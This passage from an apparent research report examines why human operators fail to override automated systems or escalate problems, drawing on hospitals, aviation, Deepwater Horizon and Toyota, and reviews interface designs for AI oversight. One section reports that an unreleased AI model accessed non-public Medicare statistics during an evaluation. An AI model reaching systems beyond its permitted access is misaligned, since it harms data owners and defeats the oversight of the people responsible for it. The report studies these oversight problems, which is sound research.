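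Staff may still have told someone about many of the other 70%. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, reports that about 90% of the MERIT patients who met the criteria were referred to intensive care teams, in both groups of hospitals. This is hard to reconcile with the 30% unless it includes referrals through the ordinary chain of doctors. If so, many nurses and doctors did escalate, but by a route that may have been slower.

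The EPOCH protocol also notes that fewer than half of the patients whom MERIT hospitals urgently admitted to intensive care had met the criteria, so even perfect compliance would have missed the rest. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* points out that MERIT may also have been too small to detect a real benefit. It reports lower long-term mortality among surgical patients at one hospital after 12 months of preparation. Staff there made 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients, 5.6 times the MERIT rate. But people recovering from major surgery are more likely than average to need the team, so the higher rate doesn't show that staff were 5.6 times as willing to call.

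More recent figures come from *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* (2015), a study of charts that tell staff whom to call at each level of danger. Doctors can change the limits for an individual patient, for example when someone's blood pressure is always low. The table leaves out readings covered by such a change.

| Response the chart called for | Readings that required a call | No call made |
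|---|---|---|
| Emergency team | 165 | 40% |
| Multidisciplinary team | 511 | 65% |
| Nurse | 1,706 | 78% |
| All levels | 2,382 | 72% |

Staff responded more often when the readings were worse, so they weren't ignoring the charts. Among emergency-level readings, they called about all 13 with a pulse above 140, but only 12 of the 34 with oxygen saturation below 90%. The numbers are small, but one possible reason for the difference is that a nurse can often raise a patient's oxygen herself and may want to see whether that works before calling.

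The charts also had a category for staff who were simply worried about a patient. It had four entries across two levels, and staff made a call in every case. These entries are probably weak evidence of how nurses respond to worry, because a nurse who worried but didn't call had no reason to record the worry.

As with overrides, a count of missing calls doesn't show how many did harm, because some of these patients may have recovered without help.

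Fear doesn't seem to be the main reason that nurses fail to call the emergency team. When Jones and colleagues surveyed 351 nurses at an Australian teaching hospital in 2006, only 2% said they held back for fear of criticism of their care, and 10% for fear that others would think the patient wasn't sick enough. But 72% said they would call the ward's covering doctor before the emergency team, which was against the hospital's rules. Nurses may underreport fear in a survey, but an old habit of calling the doctor first could explain most of the failures to call the team, even if few nurses were afraid.

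### Landing from an unstable approach

An approach to a runway is unstable if, below a set height, the aircraft is outside limits such as those for speed, rate of descent or position. Airlines usually require the crew to go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, put unstable approaches at 3.5–4% of all approaches and found that crews continue 95–97% of them. Out of 10,000 approaches, 350 to 400 are unstable, and crews go around from about 10 to 20 of those.

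The report claims that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. This figure comes from multiplying the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing by the 83% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, that a go-around could have avoided. But excursions are only one kind of landing accident, and just over half of them followed a stable approach. IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts* lists an unstable approach as a contributing factor in 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020. This narrower measure is a better guide to how much the rule about unstable approaches could achieve.

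To find out why crews continue unstable approaches, the Foundation commissioned a survey of 2,340 pilots. About half had both continued an unstable approach and gone around within the past five years. The researchers randomly chose which kind of event each of these pilots would describe, so the two groups should have been similar. Pilots gave most answers on a six-point scale.

| | Described a go-around | Described continuing |
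|---|---|---|
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| General willingness to challenge the crew | 4.92 | 4.96 |
| Felt they had made the right decision | 5.74 | 3.51 |
| Company reprimands pilots for continuing | 50% | 45% |
| Company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |

Of the factors concerning the situation itself, pilots differed by far the most on how risky it seemed. Most pilots who continued had noticed that the approach was outside the limits but didn't think it was dangerous. Many also thought the limits were unrealistic. In a separate part of the survey, pilots said they could correct speed and descent rate as late as about 500 feet above the ground, although many rules require a stable approach by 1,000 feet.

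Blajev and Curtis also emphasise rank. They report that pilots who continued an approach were more likely than those who went around to feel pressure from the crew to land and to feel inhibited by the authority structure in the cockpit. Somebody had prompted the crew to go around in 56% of the go-arounds and 13% of the continued approaches. That difference is large, but a colleague is also more likely to speak up when the approach looks worse. The two groups were equally willing in general to challenge the crew, and they differed by only a quarter of a point on the survey's overall measure of how well crew members kept one another safe. Rank probably prevents some go-arounds, but judging by these figures, it seems to matter less than the pilots' belief that they can land safely.

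Fear of punishment for a false alarm explains even less, since hardly anyone thought that the company reprimanded pilots for going around. Pilots also rarely blamed company pressure to land. The temptation to complete a nearly finished flight is harder to measure, because people may not recognise it in themselves. An older Foundation study of 76 accidents and serious incidents found that crews had pressed on despite warning signs in 42% of them, but investigators who make such judgements already know how the flight ended, which may bias them.

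The researchers randomly assigned which event each pilot described but didn't control what happened in the cockpit, so the survey is less like an experiment than the random assignment suggests. The events were about three years old on average, and a pilot who landed safely may since have decided that the approach was never very dangerous. Also, 36% of the sample described a continued approach and 16% a go-around, and the report doesn't explain the difference.

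A pilot who continues an approach when a rule requires going around nearly always lands without trouble, and each safe landing makes the rule seem less necessary. But the pilots who continued were much less satisfied with their decision than those who went around. Studies usually find the opposite, that people regret changing course more than continuing. The written rule may have changed what these pilots considered normal, even though they didn't follow it.

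Continuing an unstable approach can also be the right decision. Flight crews report that one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits, and Blajev and Curtis accept that pilots should go around only when continuing is the greater risk. But crews continue 97% of unstable approaches, almost certainly including some of the worst ones. A couple of airlines told the project privately that their compliance with go-around policy was close to 100%, so the industry's low rate isn't inevitable.

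### Alarms and authority on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people. According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), a gas detector would set off an alarm in three control locations, including the bridge. The general alarm, which warned the whole crew, sounded only if someone at one of those locations switched it on.

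Staff had also set some detectors to "inhibited", so that gas would show on the control panel but no alarm would sound. The chief electronics technician testified that this was standard practice, meant to keep false alarms from waking people at night. By default, therefore, the sleeping crew would get no warning unless somebody on watch decided that the danger was real.

The rig's owner, Transocean, defended this arrangement in a statement quoted in Stabroek News' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010), saying that the general alarm's configuration was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice. This defense has some merit, because a crew woken every night by false alarms may learn to ignore them. Transocean also said that the individual alarms were in good condition and not bypassed, which contradicts the technician. An audit seven months earlier had found two gas detectors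 and seven fire detection devices out of order, though the crew may have repaired them afterward.

The technician, Michael Williams, had already told his supervisors that the alarm system was inhibited, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*. They replied that they had orders to keep it that way. Someone who gets this answer learns that reporting the next disabled alarm is probably pointless. Crew members had also bypassed an automatic shutdown on a control panel near the drill floor. The chief electrician heard that it had been bypassed for five years and that the entire fleet did the same.

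At about 21:50 on the night of the accident, an officer on the bridge felt the rig jolt and saw several gas alarms. Someone on the drill floor phoned her to report a problem with the well, and the first explosion followed immediately. Someone in the engine control room also called to ask what was happening. She didn't mention the gas or advise them to shut down the engines, which may have ignited the second explosion. She hadn't been trained to do either and knew of no procedure that required it. The crew's first official warning came when she sounded the general alarm, apparently after the explosions had begun.

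The US Coast Guard suggests that the crew may not have sounded the alarm earlier because BP and Transocean executives were visiting. That is possible, since the captain was showing them the bridge at the time, but there is direct testimony that the officer lacked training. She also faced a difficult choice about whether to shut down the engines. Doing so might have prevented or delayed an explosion, but the rig needed their power to hold its position, and drifting could have damaged its connection to the well.

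The crew could still try to disconnect the rig from the well, which was feeding the fire, but it was unclear who could order this. An offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to a well, and the captain was in charge when it was moving or in an emergency. Command was divided this way because of a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered. After the explosions, nobody announced that the captain had taken over.

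The supervisor responsible for the seabed equipment came to the bridge and said he was disconnecting. The captain told him to calm down and refused to let him. A well site leader at the controls said the crew had already closed the well, then told the supervisor to go ahead, and the supervisor pressed the button. About five minutes later the installation manager arrived. The captain asked him for permission to disconnect, received it and gave the order. The supervisor replied that he had already tried.

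The captain didn't know that he had the authority to disconnect the rig himself. His delay may have made no difference, because the supervisor found that the system had no hydraulic power and the signal had never left the panel. The Coast Guard's account doesn't show that an order a few minutes sooner would have worked. The case is strong evidence that unclear authority can make a person in charge wait for permission even when his ship is on fire, but weak evidence that the wait led to deaths.

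### Waiting for more facts

Organisations can also be slow to report a problem they know about. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says the model was searching for answers during an evaluation and did not reach personal health records. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, the company learned of the access in August and told the government on 10 September in an email to a publicly available address.

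Twelve weeks passed between the breach and the email, but for most of that time OpenAI didn't know there was anything to report. The delay after it found out was between ten days and about six weeks.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Asked why the company hadn't contacted ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He called the response inadequate and said it was better to inform people even with partial information.

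Waiting for more facts can prevent a false alarm, but in this case it also kept the government from starting its own checks. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

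## Which interface designs produce more warranted overrides?

Interface design can change whether operators look at the evidence and how much work it takes to act on it, though a better interface would not have made OpenAI write to the Australian government any sooner. Any design that makes people disagree with a system more often will probably produce needless overrides as well as warranted ones, so researchers have to count both for a trial to be useful.

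### Deciding before seeing the answer

If a pump displays a recommended rate before the nurse has examined the patient, she may never form a view of her own. A designer can hide the recommendation until she has entered her own rate. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose. Forcing functions should help operators who accept a recommendation without checking it, but they offer little to those who have checked and are afraid of a reprimand.

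*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested forcing with 199 Americans online. Participants looked at a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and misidentified the ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Depending on the forcing version, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

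| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With forcing, people followed fewer wrong suggestions, and when they rejected one, they mostly found the right ingredient. They still did much worse than people who had no AI on questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong.

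Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that people picked the wrong ingredient on about 28% of those questions without forcing and about 33% with it. That estimate is rough, and some of the extra mistakes may come from people who never clicked to see the suggestion. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes the experiment as reducing reliance on correct predictions. Per 100 questions, forcing led to about five more right answers where the AI was wrong and about four fewer where it was right. This tradeoff hardly matters for meals, but it would be worthwhile where a missed error does several times as much harm as a needless override.

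Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The evidence is mainly a correlation: people who liked and trusted the AI did worse when it was wrong. That could happen under any design, because people who trust an AI tend to follow it. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but they weren't significantly less willing to use them. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other either, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

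Results from medicine are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment on psychiatric violence risk with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy mental effort. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists, cites a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues whose title calls forcing strategies ineffective against diagnostic biases.

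Making the advice easier to check may work better than making people think harder. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem alone.

Another reason to let people judge first is that AI advice can make them less willing to admit that they don't know an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong. Paying people for correct answers made them more willing to admit it, but barely changed the effect of the advice. An operator who doesn't recognise that she is unsure has little reason to ask for help, so judging first might also encourage escalation, though that last step is a guess.

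However, people can become attached to their first answer. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants answered a question and could then revise their answer if the AI disagreed. Those with a reason to worry about their image rejected the AI's recommendations in favour of their own worse answers. A nurse who has just entered a rate in front of a colleague might do the same.

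### Adding a second opinion

A second opinion might help an operator who has noticed a problem but doubts her judgement, because she would no longer be alone in disagreeing with the machine. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which people used an AI to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative.

In the first two experiments, with 428 and 516 participants, some people saw a second opinion on every review. They generally followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones, and they were no more accurate overall. In the second experiment, two of the four groups with second opinions were significantly less accurate than people without them. It made little difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI. The effects were larger when the second opinion disagreed with the main AI more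 often.

In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could ask for a second opinion and the others could not. Having the option still made people reject more of the AI's right answers, although only about a third of those who had it ever used it. Lu and colleagues then matched the people who had asked at least once with similar people who never had the option. In the group whose second adviser usually agreed with the AI, the 31 people who had asked followed 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for their matches, and didn't reject significantly more right ones. In the group whose adviser disagreed more often, the 44 people who had asked followed fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

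Those 31 pairs are the best evidence for second opinions on request, but the evidence is weak. The comparison was exploratory, and the researchers could match people on characteristics such as age and education but not on how much they doubted the AI. Someone who asks for another opinion probably has doubts already. The 31 people who asked also weren't very good at choosing when to do so, requesting an opinion on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

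A different arrangement keeps the AI's answer from the person altogether. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI each decide alone, and a second person settles any disagreement. If people are right with probability h and the AI with probability a, the share of correct decisions between two options is:

ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

Suppose a person and an AI decide independently, and a second person settles any disagreement. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the first person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases and disagree in 38%. The second person settles 70% of those disagreements correctly, which raises overall accuracy to about 83%. To match that with ordinary AI advice, one person would need to judge correctly, 70% of the time, whether the AI was right when it contradicted her. According to the paper's title, independent decisions improve accuracy. This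 design also doesn't require anyone to override a recommendation and explain why.

The formula assumes that people and the AI make mistakes independently. A faint tumour is hard for both to see, so the real gain could be smaller. The hospital would also need a second doctor for more than a third of its cases, and a pilot with a minute to decide couldn't use this arrangement.

### Withholding a recommendation when the system is unsure

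McLaughlin and Spiess propose letting a system answer "don't know" in borderline cases, so that fear of blame doesn't influence the operator's decision. She can't get into trouble for disagreeing with that answer, and she also learns from it that the case is close.

An example adapted from their model shows both benefits. The operator and the system each have a warning reading that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither has access to the other's. The machine is about to fail if the two readings add up to 1 or more. Stopping a machine that is not about to fail is as bad as running one that is. The system recommends stopping the machine if its reading is above 1/2, but in the last row of the table it makes no recommendation when its reading is between 1/3 and 2/3.

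| Share of decisions that are wrong | Operator who weighs the advice sensibly | Operator who never dares to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 25% | 25% |
| Recommendation every time | 12.5% | 25% |
| Recommendation withheld in the middle third | 8.3% | 13.9% |

The frightened operator gains nothing from constant recommendations, because she replaces her own reading with the system's. When the system withholds a third of them, she uses her own reading again in the closest cases. The sensible operator improves too, because she can infer from a missing recommendation that the system's reading was near the middle of its range.

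This evidence comes only from modelling, and it depends on the system's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. A system with high confidence in a wrong answer would still recommend it. Operators could also take a missing recommendation as reassurance, as with unmarked mammograms, so the screen should display "no recommendation" instead of a blank space.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment comparing an AI that always gives advice with one that sometimes abstains. All the advice is correct, so the experiment can test whether abstaining makes people more willing to accept good advice, but not whether it helps them reject bad advice.

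### Supporting the operator before the decision

Airline pilots think about where they could land long before anything goes wrong. Software that recommends an airport only once an emergency has begun doesn't help with that preparation. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) compared such software with continuous support, which highlights problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, in colour throughout the flight. Continuous support should help an operator who would otherwise lose track of the situation or run out of time.

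Thirty-two professional pilots used the software in a flight simulator, eight with each version. In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed while the pilots were on their way there. The software favoured Hanover but did not account for traffic, and many other flights to Hamburg would be diverting to Hanover too.

| Version of the software | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
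| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |
| Neither | 1 of 8 |

Zhang and colleagues found a significant difference only between recommendations and no AI. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a lead of at least six to four about 30% of the time. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a flawed recommendation can mislead professionals, but very weak evidence that continuous support protects them.

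The pilots' spoken reasoning is more informative. The two pilots with recommendations who thought of the traffic had both ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options. That fits the case for deciding before seeing a recommendation. The highlights could also mislead. Several pilots found it hard to ignore a red warning about a slightly wet runway in Berlin, even though they knew it wasn't a problem.

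Pilots didn't appear to override the software needlessly. When an engine failed after take-off from Geneva and the software recommended Paris, every pilot who saw the recommendation followed it, though this was an easy decision. In that scenario, pilots with both kinds of support decided about two minutes faster than pilots with neither.

Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that people can't reliably catch an AI agent's errors by reviewing its finished work, so supervision has to happen while the agent is working. They did not test an interface that supports this.

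### Showing the parts of a recommendation

A system that combines several kinds of evidence could show which conclusion each kind supports. If those conclusions conflict, the operator has a reason to look more closely, which should help operators who rely too heavily on the system's overall answer.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI gave an overall verdict that was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications.

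| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode the AI when it was right | 30.2% | 25.3% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Overrode wrong advice when the parts agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Overrode wrong advice when the parts disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% |

The design reduced needless overrides, but it also reduced the warranted ones it was supposed to encourage. People treated agreement between the AI's two partial verdicts as confirmation and ignored disagreement. In this experiment, the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that it was right. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake.

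Participants with the separate verdicts were 2.2 percentage points more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even a real gain would not have meant that they were better at spotting errors, since anyone who always agreed with the AI would have scored 75% and no group averaged more than 67%. More than two thirds of all overrides were needless.

Outside the laboratory, disagreement between a system's parts may well indicate an error, and people might learn to use it if they found out how their decisions turned out. Mishra and colleagues gave no such feedback. They suggest showing the parts only when they conflict, which would avoid the false reassurance, but they haven't tested this. The operator would also need to know how often the system is wrong when its parts disagree.

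### Changing the default itself

The designs discussed so far change what the operator knows or when she learns it. Designers can also change what happens if the operator does nothing, or how hard it is for her to depart from the default. These changes are supported mostly by inference and modelling, so the case for them deserves less confidence.

**Requiring an active choice.** A pump with no pre-filled concentration would not start until the nurse entered one, so she could not accept a preset out of inertia or take it as advice. In the organ donation experiment, people who had to choose agreed to donate almost as often as people whose default was donation, so removing a default can reveal what people want. But people can make an active choice without thinking, as users of coding agents may do when they approve nearly every prompt. A nurse in a hurry might type the usual number from memory,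 with the added risk of mistyping it.

An interface that requires a written reason only for overrides discourages them by making them more work than accepting. Requiring a reason for both would equalize the effort, so the override threshold would depend only on the harms. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* counts giving reasons for acceptance or rejection among the forcing functions that reduce over-reliance, but the benefit may not last through a working week. At 20 seconds each, reasons for 1,000 decisions would take more than five hours, and people would soon paste in the same sentence every time. Asking for reasons for a random sample of acceptances would take less time, but it would only partly remove the imbalance.

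**Some systems stop safely when no one responds.** Many trains, for example, brake automatically if the driver stops responding. This protects people when the operator is absent or overwhelmed, though it doesn't make her more likely to override the system. It also causes needless stops. If one unattended action in 1,000 is wrong, stopping every time is worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than 999 times as much harm as a needless stop. The designer also has to find a state that is safe. For a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, that might mean holding the last approved rate and alerting a second nurse.

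**Making actions reversible would make users' overrides more useful.** Users often notice an agent's mistake straight away but too late to undo the damage. An agent could move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, or wait ten minutes before sending an email.

Being able to undo the override matters just as much. The tennis umpires may have become reluctant to call "out" partly because nobody can resume a rally once the call has stopped it. An operator may hesitate to press a button that abandons a day's work but be willing to press one that pauses it. Making overrides reversible takes storage and time, and people may check less carefully when they know they can undo a mistake, which is sensible if they really can recover everything important.

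**An interface can ask about fewer, larger decisions.** For example, an agent could ask its user to approve one plan instead of 50 commands. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated reviewer fatigue using 125 possible agent actions, two thirds of which were unsafe to run without approval. The simulated reviewer catches every unsafe action up to a fixed number of reviews. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

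When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action for review let 57% of the unsafe ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced that share to 42%, even though some unsafe actions then ran without review. No real person took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption about fatigue. The percentages are also a poor guide to ordinary work, in which most actions are harmless.

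The evidence from human users is mixed. Claude Code's users reject plans more often than single requests, but seeing fewer prompts didn't help people block overreach in Yan's experiment. A large request can also hide a small problem, such as the loss of altitude restrictions when a pilot selects a new runway. A plan should therefore list any step that the user can't undo, and the agent should ask again if it departs from the plan.

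### Planting errors and telling people whether they caught them

An operator may stop checking because she never finds anything wrong. Her manager could plant errors among the system's real outputs and tell her afterwards whether she caught them. Airport security software does this by adding an image of a weapon to some X-rays of passengers' bags, then displaying a notice to the screener that the image was a test.

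Suppose a system makes one error per 1,000 outputs and the manager plants 20 more. The operator now encounters about 21 errors per 1,000 outputs, so checking seems much more worthwhile. The manager also learns what share of errors the operator catches, which he can't learn from a log of overrides. Measuring this share well takes many planted errors. If the operator catches 14 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

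The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, since obvious mistakes don't show whether operators lean towards the default. They must also be harmless if the operator misses them, as the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was.

An operator who expects errors may start to see them in correct outputs. The feedback she gets should therefore cover needless overrides as well as missed errors, or she could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The argument made here for planted errors does not establish whether the extra vigilance carries over to real errors that look different from the planted ones.

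### The designs compared

| Design | How it should help | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, or a forced wait | The operator forms her own view | Helped in an online experiment with 199 people; failed in medical studies | More needless overrides |
| Second opinion every time | She has a reason to doubt the system | Two experiments found less over-reliance but no gain in accuracy | More needless overrides |
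| Second opinion on request | She gets help when in doubt | Exploratory comparison of 31 pairs | Most people never ask |
| Independent decisions with a tie-breaker | Nobody sees a recommendation to defer to | A mathematical model and a reported gain in accuracy | A second person for every disagreement |
| Withheld recommendations | She can use her own judgement in close cases without fear | Modelling only | Operators may misread silence |
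| Continuous support | She is prepared before the decision | 32 pilots; no clear advantage over recommendations | Highlights can mislead |
| Separate verdicts from each kind of evidence | Disagreement should prompt a closer look | 240 people; fewer warranted overrides | False reassurance when the parts agree |
| Active choice | No preset to accept | Inference from organ donation | Time and typing errors |
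| Reasons for accepting and departing | Both choices take equal effort | Mainly argument | Paperwork on every decision |
| Safe time-out | Protects people when nobody responds | Argument only | Needless stops |
| Reversible actions | A late override still works | Inference from accident reports and tennis | Storage, delay and perhaps less checking |
| Fewer, larger decisions | Saves attention for what matters | A simulation; mixed results with people | Details hidden in a large request |
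| Planted errors with feedback | Checking becomes worthwhile | Argument only | Time and more false suspicions |

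## Which rules and procedures make escalation more likely?

A better screen can help a nurse recognise an overdose, but she still has to decide whether to phone the anaesthetist. A hospital can remove the need for that decision by having the system make the call automatically unless staff cancel it. This applies management by exception to escalation.

### Calling a specialist by default

Palliative care specialists relieve symptoms and help seriously ill patients decide which treatments they want. Hospital doctors can ask them for a consultation but often don't. In a trial published in JAMA in 2024, Katherine Courtright and colleagues used the electronic record at 11 US hospitals to order a consultation automatically for patients 65 or older with advanced lung disease, kidney failure or dementia. Doctors could cancel the order.

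Every hospital began with usual care and later switched to the default order, so the researchers could compare the two while allowing for changes over time. The main analysis covered 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours.

| | Usual care | Default order |
|---|---|---|
| Received a consultation | 16.6% | 43.9% |
| Average time from admission to consultation | 4.6 days | 3.4 days |
| Died in hospital | 4.2% | 4.7% |

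The main outcome, length of stay, didn't change. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a median of about five days in both groups. The difference in deaths was not significant after adjustment. But patients in the default group were more likely to be discharged with a do-not-resuscitate order, and more likely to go to a hospice.

Doctors cancelled fewer than 10% of the default orders, according to the National Institute on Aging, which helped to fund the trial. So in nearly half of cases the order stood but no consultation took place. HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain* suggests staffing as a possible reason. Even with a default order, a consultation needs an available specialist, and the trial hadn't required hospitals to hire more of them.

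HealthDay also reports that stays were almost 10% shorter among patients who got a consultation because of the default. The default produced about 27 extra consultations per 100 patients, so a 10% cut for those patients would shorten the average stay by about 2.7%. That is within the trial's margin of error, but the measured difference was only about 0.5%.

Needless consultations add to specialists' workload and may make patients wait longer. Age and diagnosis are crude criteria, and the trial did not measure how many consultations were unnecessary.

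*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 562 people with advanced cancer, chosen by an algorithm, at a network of outpatient clinics. Default orders raised palliative care consultations from 8% to 44%, and the share of patients who received cancer drugs near the end of life fell from 16% to 6%. Clinicians who opted out had to give a reason. Such one-sided requirements usually make it harder to challenge a machine's output, but here the requirement made it harder to cancel a request for a second clinician. The trial can't separate the effect of the default from the effect of having to give a reason.

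### Alarms that call for help themselves

Treatment for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing can't wait a day the way a palliative consultation can. Staff in the MERIT trial often didn't call the emergency team even when a patient met the criteria. An automatic trigger would remove that hesitation, but the response would still depend on who receives the alert.

At Washington University in St. Louis, Bailey and colleagues (2013) sent computer alerts to the nurse in charge of the ward and found no improvement in deaths or transfers to intensive care. Kollef and colleagues (2014), at the same university, sent the alerts straight to the rapid response team in a randomised trial of 571 patients. Deaths and transfers were again about the same, but patients went home roughly a day earlier.

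Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, had better results when nurses at a remote centre screened the alerts. Its software scored patients every hour, and the remote nurses reviewed each alert before phoning the hospital's rapid response nurse. They dealt with many of the false alarms, which kept ward staff from learning to ignore alerts. Escobar and colleagues (2020) compared patients who crossed the alert threshold at 19 hospitals before and after the system arrived. Deaths within 30 days were about 16% lower with the system, though this was not a randomised trial and other improvements may have contributed.

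An automatic trigger also can't respond to what nobody has measured. Early warning scores combine vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure into one number. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need to escalate care* notes that avoidable deaths persist in hospitals that use these scores, often because staff are slow to recognise changes in a patient's appearance or behaviour. A nurse or parent may notice those changes hours earlier, so hospitals also need a way for people to call for help.

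### What happens when a Toyota worker pulls the cord

The best-known procedure of this kind is Toyota's andon cord, which hangs beside the assembly line and switches on lamps when a worker pulls it. A pull sets off a slower sequence than the immediate stop many people expect, according to Jeffrey Liker's *The Toyota Way* (2004).

Suppose each car spends 60 seconds at a workstation. After 35 seconds, a worker finds that a bolt won't tighten and pulls the cord. A yellow lamp shows the station's number and a tune plays, but the line keeps moving. The team leader has 25 seconds to get there. If she fixes the bolt in time, she pulls the cord again and the line never stops. If she doesn't, that section of the line halts when the car reaches the end of the station. By then, the neighbouring workers have also finished their tasks. A few cars stored between sections let the rest of the factory run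 for several more minutes.

The pull therefore reverses the default, so that if nobody does anything more, the section stops instead of the car moving on. A nurse's phone call about a pump doesn't change the default. A busy team leader can't keep the section running by ignoring a pull. The worker also doesn't have to be sure that the problem justifies a stop, because the leader has 25 seconds to decide that.

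In a 1992 Harvard Business School case on Toyota's Kentucky plant, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that the average worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that one of those pulls typically stopped the line. The other pulls may still have flagged real problems, because many problems take only seconds to fix.

Most of the burden of responding to a cord pull falls on the team leader, who can reach the station in time only because Toyota doesn't give her a full set of assembly tasks. A company that installed the cord without paying for spare team leaders would get constant stoppages or, more likely, workers who stop pulling it.

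The cord has a good reputation because Toyota's cars are well made. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), Womack, Jones and Roos compared a General Motors plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, with NUMMI, a California plant that Toyota ran jointly with General Motors. Framingham had 130 assembly defects per 100 cars and NUMMI had 45, the same as a Toyota plant in Japan. Many of NUMMI's workers had previously worked for General Motors on the same site, so better recruits probably don't explain the difference. But Toyota had also changed the training, the management and the layout of the work, so the comparison is good evidence for the whole system but doesn't show how much the cord contributed.

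### Permission to stop dangerous work

Many companies in oil, construction and chemicals give every worker "stop-work authority", the right to halt a job that looks dangerous. A 2013 US rule made this compulsory for offshore oil and gas operators. Anyone on site may stop work or refuse a task when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, and the company may not punish them for it. The rule also requires operators to identify who has the final say at any moment, which was unclear on the Deepwater Horizon.

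Stop-work authority is harder for a worker to use than the andon cord. She has to believe that the danger is serious and imminent, and her decision stops the job immediately, before a supervisor can settle the matter quietly. The Deepwater Horizon cost about a million dollars a day to run, so an unnecessary one-hour stoppage would have cost around $42,000, and everyone on board would have known who caused it.

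Transocean's policy already gave the Deepwater Horizon's crew the authority to stop work, but this did not remove the fear of reprisals. The presidential commission on the disaster described a survey of the crew conducted a few weeks before the explosion. The reviewers judged the rig relatively strong on many aspects of safety management, but 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

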